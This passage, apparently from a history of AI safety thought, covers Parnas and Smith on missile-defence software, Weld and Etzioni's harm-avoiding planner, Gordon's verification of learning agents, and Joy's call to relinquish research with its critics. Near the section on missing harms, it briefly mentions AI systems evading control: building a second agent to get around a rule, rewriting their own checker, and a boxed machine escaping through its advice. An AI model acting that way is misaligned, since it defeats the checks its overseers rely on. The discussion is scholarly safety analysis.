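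The missile shield would have none of these opportunities. Nobody could test it under realistic conditions, because that would take a full-scale nuclear attack, and the war would be over before anyone could fix a mistake. People would have little chance to intervene, which is the problem of speed that Wiener had raised. The programmers would also have to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys that the enemy could invalidate during an attack.

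Parts of the system would be under attack while it ran. Parnas had seen software keep working after equipment failures only when designers could predict the likely failures from experience, failures were rare and independent of one another, there was spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. The system would meet none of these conditions.

Parnas then went through the methods that people hoped would help. Better software engineering reduces errors without eliminating them, and he knew how hard it was to apply. In 1977 two Navy laboratories had asked him to rebuild an existing program using the methods that academics recommended. The project was supposed to take two to four years and was still going after eight. These methods also work best for people who have built something similar, and nobody had built anything like the missile shield. Many computer scientists favoured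 mathematical proof, but it had so far worked only for programs of well under 500 lines. Parnas wrote that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted, and that he did not expect twenty years of research to change this.

Parnas distinguished two meanings of "AI." The first was any program that solves a problem that previously needed human intelligence. He had seen outstanding work of this kind, but found that each success came from careful study of one problem and offered no general technique that could be used on others. The second was programs built from rules of thumb, which researchers collected by asking human experts how they worked. Parnas thought these programs dangerous. The experts' rules turn out to be inconsistent and incomplete, so researchers add a new rule each time the program meets a case the old rules do not cover, until nobody understands the result.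 "One never knows when the program will fail," he wrote. He also doubted that anyone could reliably tell warheads from decoys by looking at objects in flight, so there might be no experts to ask.

The objection to rules of thumb applies only to the AI of 1985, but the objection about testing applies to any method of writing the software, including later ones.

McCarthy disagreed with this too. In *Computing for SDI*, a set of notes from July 1985, he wrote that "no law of computer science" prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. That is true, but Parnas had claimed that nobody could justify the confidence Reagan's goal required, not that such a law existed. McCarthy (1985) later made the more practical argument that programming errors had caused far fewer failures in the space programme than hardware had. If software mattered more in the missile shield, he reasoned,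 there was plenty of room to spend extra money and time on it. He noted that neither side seemed to have surveyed the record. Even a survey that supported him would not have settled the matter, because space engineers learn from each launch and have no enemy trying to make their assumptions false, and more money would not have bought a realistic test of the shield.

Parnas's standard is more open to challenge. He took Reagan at his word and asked whether the country could rely on the shield enough to stop fearing nuclear missiles. A much less reliable shield could satisfy a general who wanted only to make a Soviet attack less certain to succeed, and Parnas did not work out how well such a shield might perform.

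### A correct program and a wrong model

A false alarm from a warning system could start a war, whereas a failed missile shield would let missiles through. Smith presented his paper to a congress of physicians against nuclear war in Budapest, which opened on the day that Parnas resigned. He began with an incident on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officials who met to assess the threat doubted the report because international tension was not especially high, the system was new, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The alarm was caused by the moon, which had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals back to earth.

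Smith asked whether a proof could have prevented this. To prove a program correct, a computer scientist writes a specification of what the program should achieve, then shows mathematically that any system following the program will satisfy it. In Smith's example, the specification is to take a number C and produce numbers A and B such that A × B = C. A program proven to meet this specification is given 14 and answers 1 and 14. The answer is useless even though the proof is sound, because the programmer wanted 2 and 7 but forgot to exclude 1. If the programmer adds that neither number may be 1, the program can still answer −1 and −14.

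Smith concluded that such a proof shows only that two descriptions agree with each other. Both rest on a model, a simplified picture of the part of the world the program deals with. A model must leave out nearly everything to be usable, and designers have no mathematical theory for determining whether they have left out something that matters. At Thule, the designers had left out the moon, and the program could have met a specification based on the same model and still raised the same alarm. Simulated attacks would not have helped either, because the people who write simulations also work from a model.

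Computer scientists could do something about one of the problems Smith mentioned, the size of the programs. In 1985 they could prove properties of programs of up to several hundred lines, while the missile defence system would need at least ten million. Better tools might narrow that gap, but they would not reveal what a specification had left out, such as the moon. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, later made a related claim, quoted by egdaylight, that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements".

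The officials who assessed the report from Thule doubted it because they knew things that were not in the model, such as where Khrushchev was. Smith did not think that keeping people in charge was enough, however. People with only a few seconds to decide have to rely on whatever the computer shows them, and he said that a person deciding whether to annihilate Europe in that time should make his audience as uneasy as a machine doing it. People can also cause false alarms. In another incident, an operator mounted a training tape of a full-scale Soviet attack on a computer that then happened to come into service, and for some tense moments the staff thought the attack was real. Luck also mattered in 1960, since the same officials might have believed the radar during a week of crisis.

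Smith's argument applies to every computer program and every plan people make, so it cannot by itself show which systems nobody should build. Computers that sort bank cheques also rely on incomplete models, but with a launch system, a single mistake may be beyond repair and there is no time to notice it. Smith therefore wanted treaty negotiators to look for ways to slow weapons systems down. Such a treaty would limit deployment by governments but not research, and no individual scientist can bring it about by declining a contract.

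### What refusal could do

Parnas's resignation started a public argument that probably would not have happened if he had stayed on the panel. The main journal for American computing professionals reprinted his essays, and Bowyer (2002) was still using the dispute to teach computing ethics seventeen years later. People listened partly because he was still working for the Navy, which made him hard to dismiss as an opponent of the military.

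Parnas's departure did not stop the project. The panel carried on without him, and a panel's advice becomes more favourable to a project when the doubters leave. SDI and Strategic Computing both found other people to take the contracts, and money was a strong reason to take them. Several people told Parnas that they knew nobody could build the software, but wanted the project to continue because it might pay for good research. He replied that this was an inefficient way to fund good research, since most of the officials who chose the projects could not judge them. He also complained that every member of his panel stood to profit if the programme continued, and that none had built real battle-management software.

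The United States never built the shield that Reagan described. The government ended SDI in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, so it is hard to say how much the argument about software contributed.

If Parnas was right that nobody could make the shield trustworthy, his labour made no difference to whether it would work. By refusing, he withdrew his endorsement, which a well-known expert can do alone. The case for refusal was harder to make for speech recognition, because other people could build it, and they did. The St Andrews slide that lists Weizenbaum's objections ends by noting that AI is "out there".

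## Constraining what machines do instead of what researchers study

When a scientist refuses a contract, somebody else can still do the work. Oren Etzioni and Diana Gordon, who both later sat on the 2009 panel, tried instead to build limits into the machine. In 1994 Etzioni and Daniel Weld, his colleague at the University of Washington, published a method for keeping a program from doing damage while it carries out orders. In a 2000 paper, Gordon, a computer scientist at the US Naval Research Laboratory who later published as Diana Spears, asked how such a safeguard could keep working once the program began to learn. Both papers started from Isaac Asimov's science fiction.

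### Why nobody can program Asimov's law as he wrote it

According to Roger Clarke, a writer on information technology, Asimov worked out his Three Laws of Robotics with the editor John W. Campbell in 1940. The laws first appeared in the short story "Runaround". A robot must not injure a person or, by doing nothing, let a person come to harm. It must obey people unless that would break the first law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the first two.

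In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) took from this the idea that avoiding harm should come before obeying orders. In one of their examples, a robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy road. In another, a softbot (a software robot that acts on a computer system) is told to bring disk use below 90 per cent and deletes irreplaceable documents without backing them up. Like Wiener's bottle factory, both machines cause harm while following their orders.

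A program cannot apply the first law directly because it has no test for "harm". Weld and Etzioni considered several ways to supply one. Designers could give the machine a utility function that scores every outcome, but it would then have to find the best plan instead of any acceptable one, which in the worst case means examining every plan. They could require the machine to prove each action harmless before taking it, but such proofs in a general logic take far too long. Or they could build a machine that does not plan and engineer its reactions carefully, but they would have to redo the engineering for every new goal and for every user with a different idea of harm.

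The part of the law about inaction is harder still. A machine that followed it might turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers it could prevent. Without information about what the people around it were trying to do, it might also clear away things they were still using. Weld and Etzioni guessed that users would find this extremely annoying. They sketched how a designer might extend their method to cover other people's actions, but they worked out in detail only how an agent can avoid doing damage itself.

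### Two conditions that a planner can check

They built their method on a planner, a program that receives a description of the world, a goal, and a list of possible actions and their effects. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal.

The stricter of their two conditions is dont-disturb, which names a statement that the agent must never make false. Let W₀ be the world at the start and Wⱼ the world after step j of a plan with n steps. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n:

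if C is true in W₀, then C is true in Wⱼ

The test applies separately to each thing that C covers, such as each file on a disk. The agent does not have to fix violations that existed before it started. If the rule is that nobody else may read Al Gore's files, and others can already read one of them, the agent can leave it that way. An agent that does nothing therefore obeys every dont-disturb rule, so any set of these rules is consistent, whereas ordinary requirements can contradict one another, and no general procedure can always detect when they do.

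The weaker condition, restore, applies only at the end of the plan and gives way to the goal G:

if C is true in W₀, then C is true in Wₙ, or G requires C to be false

A user might want the agent to recompress any file it had to uncompress. Weld and Etzioni ranked dont-disturb above the user's orders and restore below them. The agent should therefore refuse an order to free disk space if it can do so only by destroying valuable documents, but it should obey an order even if that means leaving a file uncompressed.

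### From an order to a safe plan

Suppose the softbot has orders to reduce disk use and works under this rule, in which ∨ means "or" and f stands for any file:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

Under this rule, anything that is a file at the start must always be either on backup tape or still on the disk. Before the planner adds the deletion of a document named paper.tex to its plan, it compares each effect of the deletion with each rule. The deletion would take paper.tex off the disk, so the check returns the condition that the deletion is harmful if paper.tex is not on tape.

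The planner has four ways to respond to such a conflict:

- Disavow: if the effect was already true at the start, the action is allowed. A temporary file that the agent made for itself did not exist at the start, so the agent may delete it.
- Confront: if the action does damage only in some circumstances, the planner makes sure that they do not arise. A command that moves a file may overwrite another of the same name, so the planner first checks that there is no such file.
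- Evade: the planner adds steps that make the harmful condition false.
- Refuse: the planner drops the action and looks for another way to reach the goal.

The planner cannot disavow the deletion of paper.tex, because the file existed at the start. It cannot confront the problem either, because deletion always removes a file. It can evade the problem only if paper.tex is on tape after the deletion. Deleting a file does not put it on tape, so having paper.tex on tape beforehand becomes a new subgoal. The planner adds an action that copies the file to tape and checks that action against the rules as well.

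The finished plan copies paper.tex to tape and then deletes it from the disk. The document is at first only on disk, then in both places, then only on tape, so the rule holds throughout. Without a working tape drive, the planner has to find something else to delete, and if there is nothing else, it refuses the order.

Each check is quick, and the time it takes grows with the number of effects times the length of the rule. The checks' impact on the whole search is harder to predict. Ruling out actions leaves fewer plans to look through, but the safe ones may be longer, and the planner may search forever without finding one.

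To follow restore rules, the planner first finds a safe plan for the goal and then adds goals for cleaning up. To print a compressed file, for example, it uncompresses the file, prints it and compresses it again. Cleaning up can make a new mess, as when someone wiping a kitchen counter drops crumbs on a clean floor, so the planner has to check those steps too. It can also choose a plan that makes an irreversible mess when another plan would have made none. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they investigated, because most actions in software and kitchens are reversible.

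They had no good way to handle harms that come in degrees. For example, making an omelette uses up eggs, and a sensible rule would require the agent to use as few as possible. To obey it, the planner may have to compare every plan that produces an omelette, the same difficulty that had led them to avoid utility functions.

### Keeping a proof after the machine learns

Weld and Etzioni's planner works from fixed descriptions of its actions. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), Gordon took up their call to make machines safe, but focused on agents that change their own plans after deployment. Before release, designers might prove that such an agent obeys a rule, but the agent could then learn something that invalidates the proof.

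She set aside harm in general and worked with specific rules, such as "Never delete a user's file." Her main illustration is a mission to another planet with two rovers and a lander. The far rover hands its samples to the nearer one, which carries them to the lander. Each machine's plan is a finite-state automaton, which is a set of states, such as collecting or delivering, with conditions for moving between them. One rule is that the nearer rover must never deliver while the lander is transmitting to Earth. Another is that whenever the far rover has delivered, the lander must eventually receive. "Never" and "eventually" rules are among the most common in the field.

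Gordon used model checking to prove that a plan obeys a rule. In this method, a program searches every state the plan can reach and reports any violation. Engineers had already used it on real systems, and in one case it found an error that would have caused earthquake-protection equipment to make a building shake more. By 1994 researchers had checked a system with 10¹²⁰ states, although the shortcuts that made this possible do not work in every case. When there are several agents, their states multiply. Three agents with 45 states each have 91,125 joint states, and a fourth similar agent would bring the total to about 4.1 million. An agent that has to repeat the search after each thing it learns may be too slow to be useful.

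Gordon therefore asked which changes to a plan cannot break a rule that it already obeys. The answer depends on the kind of change and the kind of rule:

| Change to the plan | "Never" rule | "Eventually" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an action or a route between states | Safe | Safe |
| Narrow the conditions for taking a route | Safe | Safe |
| Switch an action to another existing route, or stay put instead of moving on | Safe for a single plan | Recheck |
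| Add an action or a new route | Recheck | Recheck |

If the lander's transmitter breaks, for example, the lander can delete "transmit" from its plan without checking anything. A plan is in effect a set of permitted sequences of actions, and if every sequence in the set obeys the rule, so does every sequence left after the deletion. Changing a single plan so that the agent stays put instead of moving on adds no new action, so it cannot break a "never" rule, but the agent may then wait forever instead of doing something it was supposed to do eventually.

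When each agent has its own plan, the third row of the table no longer holds, and only removing and narrowing remain safe. A lander that stays in its transmitting state may do nothing new individually, but the group can reach a combination of states that it could not reach before.

These guarantees are therefore strongest for an agent that learns to do less. Removing enough from a plan leaves it with no permitted sequences, and such a plan breaks no rules. Gordon noted that the agent must also check that its plan is not useless, and she was still developing a quick way to do this.

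### How much time the shortcuts saved

For the other changes, Gordon wrote programs that recheck only what the change could have affected. If a plan already obeys the rule "never do e" and the agent learns to do c along an existing route, the program need only confirm that c is not e. Her test for "eventually" rules is nearly as simple, but it sometimes rejects a safe change. A more general method, for changes with wider effects, restarts the search from the altered part of the plan.

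She timed these programs on a Sun workstation with randomly generated plans for three agents, running each one thirty times. These are the average times when each agent had 45 states:

| Change and rule | Full recheck | Shortcut | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| New action on an existing route, "never" rule | 0.205 s | 0.000002 s | about 100,000 |
| New action on an existing route, "eventually" rule, quick test | 2,871 s | 0.000006 s | about 480 million |
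| The same, general method | 2,871 s | 2,424 s | 1.2 |
| Random change to one agent's plan, "eventually" rule, general method | 0.77 s | 0.09 s | 8 |

Gordon reported the second result as a half-billion-fold speed-up, but the two methods did different jobs. The quick test gives a single verdict, while the full recheck found every violation the new action caused, an average of more than 12,500 per run, and each one set off a further search. In the last row, where the changes happened to cause no violations, the full recheck took less than a second. Stopping the full recheck at the first violation would presumably have narrowed the gap, though probably not closed it.

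The quick test also wrongly rejected many changes, though it never approves one that breaks the rule. With 25 states per agent, a third of its verdicts were false alarms, and with 45 states, half were. At the larger size it rejected about 73 per cent of the changes, so most of its rejections were wrong. Gordon answered that an agent can test one possible change after another until one passes, and still finish long before a single full recheck. That is a fair reply if the agent has plenty of changes to choose from. But an agent that needs a change the test wrongly rejects must use the general method instead, which saved only about 16 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant at the level she used.

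Even with better methods, large systems remain hard to verify. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, a computer scientist who works on verification, said that people can still read a machine's high-level rules when there are very many of them, but that the methods for proving things about those rules do not scale so well. His answer was to keep the decision-making part as small as possible.

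### Wrong effects and missing harms

Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent starts with complete and correct information, that nothing else changes the world while it works, and that each action has exactly the effects listed for it. They stated these assumptions openly and ended by asking how to relax them. Suppose a softbot copies everything in a folder to tape and then empties the folder. If the user saves a new document there between the two steps, the softbot destroys it. The plan still satisfies the formal rule, because the document did not exist at the start.

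An agent can also be wrong about what it is looking at. *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, a post from the rescue robotics centre CRASAR, describes a researcher who told the press that a robot met Asimov's first law because it could avoid people, when it actually avoided sources of heat. Even a correct proof that the robot never touches a heat source would not protect a person whose thick clothing hid their warmth. Smith had made the same point in 1985 about the radar that mistook the moon for missiles.

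Gordon's proofs cover even less of the world, because they are about which actions the machines take and in what order, and the designers have to know which actions lead to harm. One of her own examples shows how hard that can be. In 1991, New York's electric utilities could not meet demand, and the telephone company AT&T connected its own generators to the local grid to help. This caused an overload that cut off AT&T's power. Its regional network failed, the failure spread across the country, and air travel stopped nationwide. Gordon expected software agents to make such decisions in future and offered her method as a way to keep them safe. But a model checker would have detected this mistake only if someone had already included the links between the generators, the telephone network and air traffic control in the model.

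The list of rules can be incomplete even when the model is right. The safe plan for paper.tex copies the file to tape. If the document is confidential and other people can read the tape, the plan does harm that no rule covers. The user can add a rule about confidentiality, but only after thinking of it. Weld and Etzioni asked whether conditions like theirs were the right way to represent harm, and Gordon wrote that much more work remained on finding properties that express Asimov's laws. Gordon's method also could not handle deadlines, so a lander that received its samples after a thousand years would satisfy "eventually".

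These gaps matter more as the machine becomes more capable, because a better planner finds more of the plans that pass every check and still do damage. Omohundro predicted that a system with a revulsion to changing its own code would build a second agent to make the changes. A dont-disturb rule would prevent this only if the effects listed for "build an agent" included everything the new agent would do. Gordon's agents also check themselves, which works because their learning changes the plan but not the checking program. A machine that could rewrite all its own software could rewrite the checker too.

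One partial remedy is for the machine to notice that its model no longer fits and ask a person for help. Horvitz (2014) still listed this as an open question in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, twenty years after Weld and Etzioni's paper.

### Constraints compared with a ban

Despite these weaknesses, constraints have practical advantages over a ban on research. A company can put a dont-disturb rule into its softbot without asking its competitors, whereas a ban works only if nearly everyone who could do the research keeps to it. Constraints also don't require anyone to decide which experiments are too dangerous. Scientists stay free to study what they like, including how to verify that a machine obeys its rules. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reports that the 2009 panel asked for more research on such verification.

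Weld and Etzioni thought makers would need such safeguards anyway, because society would reject autonomous agents without them. This is convincing for some harms. The person who buys a softbot owns the files it might delete, and will pay for one that won't delete them. But a constrained machine sometimes refuses orders or takes longer to carry them out, so if the harm falls on strangers, the buyer may prefer a machine without the constraint, and Vinge's argument about competition applies. Somebody would then have to make the constraint compulsory, and rival countries would again need an agreement, though it would cover the machines they use rather than the research they do.

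A ban also has an advantage over any constraint, because people can stop a line of research without knowing beforehand what the machine might damage. Writing a don't-disturb rule requires that knowledge, and people may want a ban precisely because they lack it.

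## Giving up dangerous research: the proposal of 2000 and its critics

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had spent twenty years trying to make computers reliable and thought they were still far from reliable. This made him doubt that anyone could build superhuman machines safely. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued for "relinquishment", by which he meant choosing not to pursue some kinds of knowledge. The essay appeared in the April issue of *Wired*, a magazine better known for promoting technology. It expanded a short talk, *Technology and Humanity Reach Crossroads*, that he had given to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences the previous October.

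### From self-replication to forbidden knowledge

Joy traced his worry to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar and heard him argue that people would soon become robots or merge with them. Joy had expected computer chips to stop improving around 2010. Progress in molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit parts, then persuaded him they could keep improving for another thirty years. He thought that by 2030 computers would be about a million times as powerful and an intelligent robot would be possible.

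His argument depends less on intelligence than on copying. It starts from the claim that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building devices molecule by molecule) and robotics could all reproduce themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, something that copies itself can turn a small accident into one with no obvious limit. For example, if one escaped device and all its copies each made a new copy every hour, there would be about 17 million devices after a day and about 280 trillion after two days.

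The second step is that knowledge alone would be enough to cause the harm. Nuclear weapons needed rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons usually needed large programmes. Joy expected the new technologies to need none of these, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Third, individuals and small groups could therefore cause it. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had killed three people with bombs over seventeen years, and Joy thought it lucky that Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

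Joy also argued that defences would fail. Drexler, the nanotechnology writer, had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of tiny machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy answered that nothing could stop such a shield from attacking the biosphere. If an accident could do unlimited damage, almost anyone could cause one, and no shield would work, the remaining option is to keep people from getting the knowledge.

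This reasoning fits an engineered plague much better than a robot. A germ needs only a host to multiply, but a robot that builds robots needs metals, chips, power and something like a factory. Joy called it "only a small step" from an intelligent robot to a robot species, but gave no reason to think that a small group could take that step. He also granted that runaway copying inside a computer network at worst disables the network.

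In his argument about machines, Joy relied more on two other dangers. He found the first in a passage quoted in Kurzweil's new book, and learned only on turning the page that Kaczynski had written it. Kaczynski argued that people might let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until society is too complicated to run without them and switching them off "would amount to suicide". Michie had worried about the same thing in 1973. Joy took the second danger from Moravec, who expected robot industries competing for matter, energy and space to drive prices beyond what people could pay. Neither danger involves self-replication, an accident or a malicious small group, so a ban on self-copying robots would not prevent them. Preventing them by giving up research would require giving up useful automation in general, which Joy never proposed.

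He wrote that people might understand what to relinquish once they had agreed, as a species, on what they wanted, but he did not list what they should give up.

### Enforcement and its precedents

Joy was more specific about enforcement. He wrote that inspectors would have to check computer networks as well as laboratories, on an unprecedented scale. Companies would need new protection for their trade secrets before they would accept such inspections. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and report violations even at high personal cost. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

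He thought that inspection is harder when forbidden work is difficult to tell from permitted work. Nuclear tests release radioactivity that other countries can measure, and governments could keep weapons research in national laboratories. But companies were developing the new technologies for sale, and the dangerous work looked much like the profitable work. Software is probably the worst case, since a forbidden program can run on the same computers as a permitted one.

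Joy's "shining example" of giving up dangerous research was the United States' unilateral decision to stop developing biological weapons. He said the government did so because these weapons would take enormous effort to create, but rogue states and terrorists could then easily copy them. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993. Joy also described the Baruch Plan of 1946, which grew out of a proposal to hand nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The United Nations never adopted the plan, and the arms race began.

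Joy's biological weapons example is weaker than he suggested. By his own account, the United States thought it was safer without the weapons, so it could give them up without trusting other countries. A country that gave up advanced computing would lose a great deal if its rivals kept it. The 1972 treaty also had no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a large secret weapons programme for years, as Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

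Joy kept his job for the time being. He believed that more reliable software made the world safer, and wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop if he came to believe the opposite, which he could now imagine happening.

### What the forecast left out

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, answered Joy the same month in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They accused him of tunnel vision, saying he had predicted how the technology would develop but left out how people would react to it.

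Their main example was nuclear power, which they detailed in a longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that uranium would soon heat and light every home. As late as 1974 experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but the country ended up with about 100. Protesters, regulators, treaties, technical problems and the competing interests of gas and coal producers had all hindered nuclear power. Genetically modified crops met similar resistance in the late 1990s. Aventis earned less than a million dollars from licensing a modified maize called StarLink, then had to spend hundreds of millions dealing with contaminated crops.

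Brown and Duguid also attacked the first step of Joy's argument. Nothing replicates by itself, they wrote, because every replicator depends on its surroundings for supplies. A virus that kills its hosts too efficiently destroys its own means of spreading. The first self-copying machines would be fragile and work only in carefully controlled conditions, so people could stop them by changing the conditions. If so, the hourly doubling in the illustration above would soon stop for lack of materials or power. This reply works well for early nanotechnology and clumsy robots, but poorly for a machine clever enough to arrange its own supplies. Brown and Duguid answered that case separately, by doubting that such a machine was near. They pointed out that robots could not learn in any significant way, though this argument holds only as long as machines remain bad at learning. They also noted that experts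 at a robotics conference in 2000, asked to rate from zero to five the possibility that robots would eventually displace people, had collectively rated it zero.

Nuclear power may also have been easier to restrict than the technologies that worried Joy. A reactor is large, expensive and easy to picket, and it needs a licence and a supply of uranium. Those features helped protesters and regulators, and Joy's main point was that the new technologies would lack them.

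Joy and his critics Brown and Duguid disagreed less than their tone suggests. Brown and Duguid listed Monsanto's decision to suspend research on sterile seeds, itself a research limit, among the social forces acting on genetic engineering. They also held that a warning can prevent what it predicts, because society can organise against the danger. By their account, Malthus extrapolated that population would grow 256-fold by 2000, and the real figure was about sixfold. But if warnings work that way, Joy was right to give one. Their main objection was to his reliance on the consciences of individual scientists, which they thought far too weak for the threat he described. They wanted new institutions on the scale of those the United States had created for atomic energy, but did not say what an institution for robotics should forbid.

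Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, thought nobody could choose wisely which technologies to give up. Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes him asking whether cars have been good or bad for society on balance. If people cannot answer that after decades of driving, he argued, they cannot judge technologies that do not exist yet. But the same ignorance undermines any confidence that developing those technologies is safe. The example of cars also understates the risk, because a society that regrets adopting them still exists and can change course.

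### Giving up less

Kurzweil agreed with Joy about the dangers and often defended him against critics who said the machines he warned about were impossible. But in *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) disagreed with him about how much to give up. He thought Joy wanted to abandon whole fields, and proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead, which means giving up particular applications and keeping the rest.

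He took one example from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare society for nanotechnology. Under its proposed guideline, researchers would not build physical devices that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Another example was a ban on devices that carry the instructions for copying themselves. In a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, each device would have to get those instructions from a secure central computer, so an escaped device that lost its connection could not reproduce.

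Kurzweil gave several reasons against a broader ban. Cancer patients would lose treatments that rely on the same methods used to engineer germs. Nanotechnology results from a trend towards smaller parts in every industry, so a ban would have to stop thousands of unrelated projects. A broad ban would also drive the work underground, where it would not be subject to ethics or regulation and where terrorists would have "a monopoly on deadly expertise".

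The last reason is only partly convincing. Kurzweil himself says the technology advances so fast because of the ordinary economy, with its many laboratories and large rewards. People working in hiding would have little of this support, so a ban might slow them a good deal even if it never stopped them.

He drew some comfort from computer viruses, which also copy themselves. He estimated their damage at well under 0.1 per cent of the benefit of computers and networks, and expected people to respond far more intensely to anything lethal. But defences against computer viruses improved because defenders learned from each attack, which works badly if the first attack is the decisive one.

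Narrow limits also require someone to identify the dangerous feature. Nanotechnologists could identify one, replication in an uncontrolled environment, but nobody had an equivalent for AI. The obvious candidate, a ban on programs that improve themselves, would not have been very narrow, because it would have covered Samuel's checkers program, which learned to improve its own play in the 1950s.

### Sealed laboratories

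Containment avoids the choice between narrow and broad bans, because researchers may study anything that stays inside a sealed laboratory. Drexler had proposed it fourteen years before Joy's essay. As Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* describes the idea, a researcher could build anything in a laboratory only a few thousandths of a millimetre across, which would have room for millions of molecular parts. A wall one centimetre thick would be ten thousand times as wide as a device a thousandth of a millimetre long, equivalent to more than fifteen kilometres of rock around a person. A tiny spark of static electricity could burn up everything inside.

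The design lets careful people continue their work safely, which removes one reason for them to leave the field or go into hiding. It does not stop a careless developer from leaving out the wall. It also does not transfer well to an intelligent machine, because Vinge's imagined prisoner could escape by giving advice, however thick the wall was.

Drexler (1986) also wanted people to get better at judging such risks before they arrived. In *Engines of Creation*, he argued that society must "learn to learn faster" to be ready for molecular machinery. He proposed formal forums for settling disputed facts, and electronic documents with links from any claim to its critics. He was at least trying to solve the problem that Dertouzos later treated as hopeless.

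### Two developers and a ban

Kurzweil's bluntest objection was that giving up a technology would be "economic suicide" for any person, company or nation that did it. Vinge had doubted that bans could hold for the same reason. A simple game shows what the argument assumes. Two developers, A and B, can each hold back from a dangerous line of research or race ahead with it. The numbers are invented for illustration, and higher numbers are better for A. B faces the same payoffs with the roles reversed.

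| A | B | A's payoff if winning is valuable | A's payoff if winning is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Holds back | 4 | 2 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Races | 1 | 1 |

When winning is valuable, A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 1, although both could have had 3 by holding back. If A alone holds back, B builds the machine anyway and A gets 0, which is the economic suicide that Kurzweil had in mind.

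Merely learning that B is holding back does not help here, since A still prefers 4 to 3. Verification helps if it lets B find out that A is cheating in time to respond. Suppose B notices with probability p and starts racing too, which leaves both with 1. Cheating then gives A an average of

4(1 − p) + 1 × p = 4 − 3p

This is less than 3 whenever p is above one third. Inspectors can therefore miss much of the cheating and still make it unprofitable, as long as they catch the rest early. Joy warned that the last step to runaway replication might come suddenly. If it does, B may not learn of the cheating until A has finished, and B's threat to join the race will not deter A.

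In the other column the lone winner gets 2, because it cannot fully control what it has built. A now prefers to hold back if B does (3 against 2), but still prefers to race if B races. Let q be A's estimate of the probability that B is holding back. Holding back is worth 3q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, so holding back is better when q is above one half. Here verification works without any threat, by making each side confident enough that the other is holding back.

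The two columns differ only in what the developers believe about the machine. Convincing developers of the danger can therefore support a ban as much as inspecting them can, though each side must still be able to see what the other is doing.

But the game has two players, and Joy expected many more. The philosopher Max More raised this problem in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. He saw no way to bind every company, government and hidden group in the world to a ban, because governments had failed to stop the spread of even nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. He thought enforcing a ban by coercion would turn it from a utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia".

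Arithmetic supports More's argument if the groups really are numerous. If each one independently has a 99 per cent chance of keeping to the ban, the chance that all of them do is about 37 per cent for a hundred groups and less than 1 per cent for five hundred. Joy's premise that small groups can do the damage therefore makes the danger worse and the remedy weaker. For AI, the prospects of a ban depend heavily on how much hardware the first dangerous machine would need, which nobody knew in 2000. If it needed as much equipment as Solomonoff's ten thousand artificial researchers, few organisations could afford it and inspectors would know where to look. If it needed only a good idea and a desktop computer, inspection would be close to hopeless.

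### Design first, or regulate

A few people outside academic AI feared loss of control as much as Joy did but still wanted someone to build superhuman AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000, with the original purpose of bringing superhuman AI about sooner. He came to believe that such a machine would be disastrous unless its designers first worked out how to give it goals that people could live with, and he made an early attempt to do so in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001).

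Yudkowsky agreed with Joy that a single mistake might be final, so people could not rely on learning from accidents. He explained why he rejected a universal ban in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), which sorts strategies by how many people have to cooperate. Some fail if one small group defects, some need most people but not all, and some need only one capable team. He thought the first kind, which includes relinquishment, was unworkable. Safe design needs only one team, provided that team builds AI before anyone else does.

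Under that condition, the least careful developer sets the timetable. If a safe design takes thirty years and an unsafe machine takes twenty, Yudkowsky's team loses however good it is. A limit on research that delayed the others by ten years would help the team more than almost any discovery it could make. Safe design and delay are therefore more compatible than a choice between Yudkowsky and Joy suggests, although a delay that also stopped the safety work would gain nothing.

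Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought superintelligent machines were too important to leave to any private team. In *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2002), he argued that the public should insist, through government, that such machines serve everyone's happiness, not just their owners'. He shared Joy's view that the problem was political as well as technical, but unlike Joy he wanted the law to let people build the machines and to govern what the machines value.

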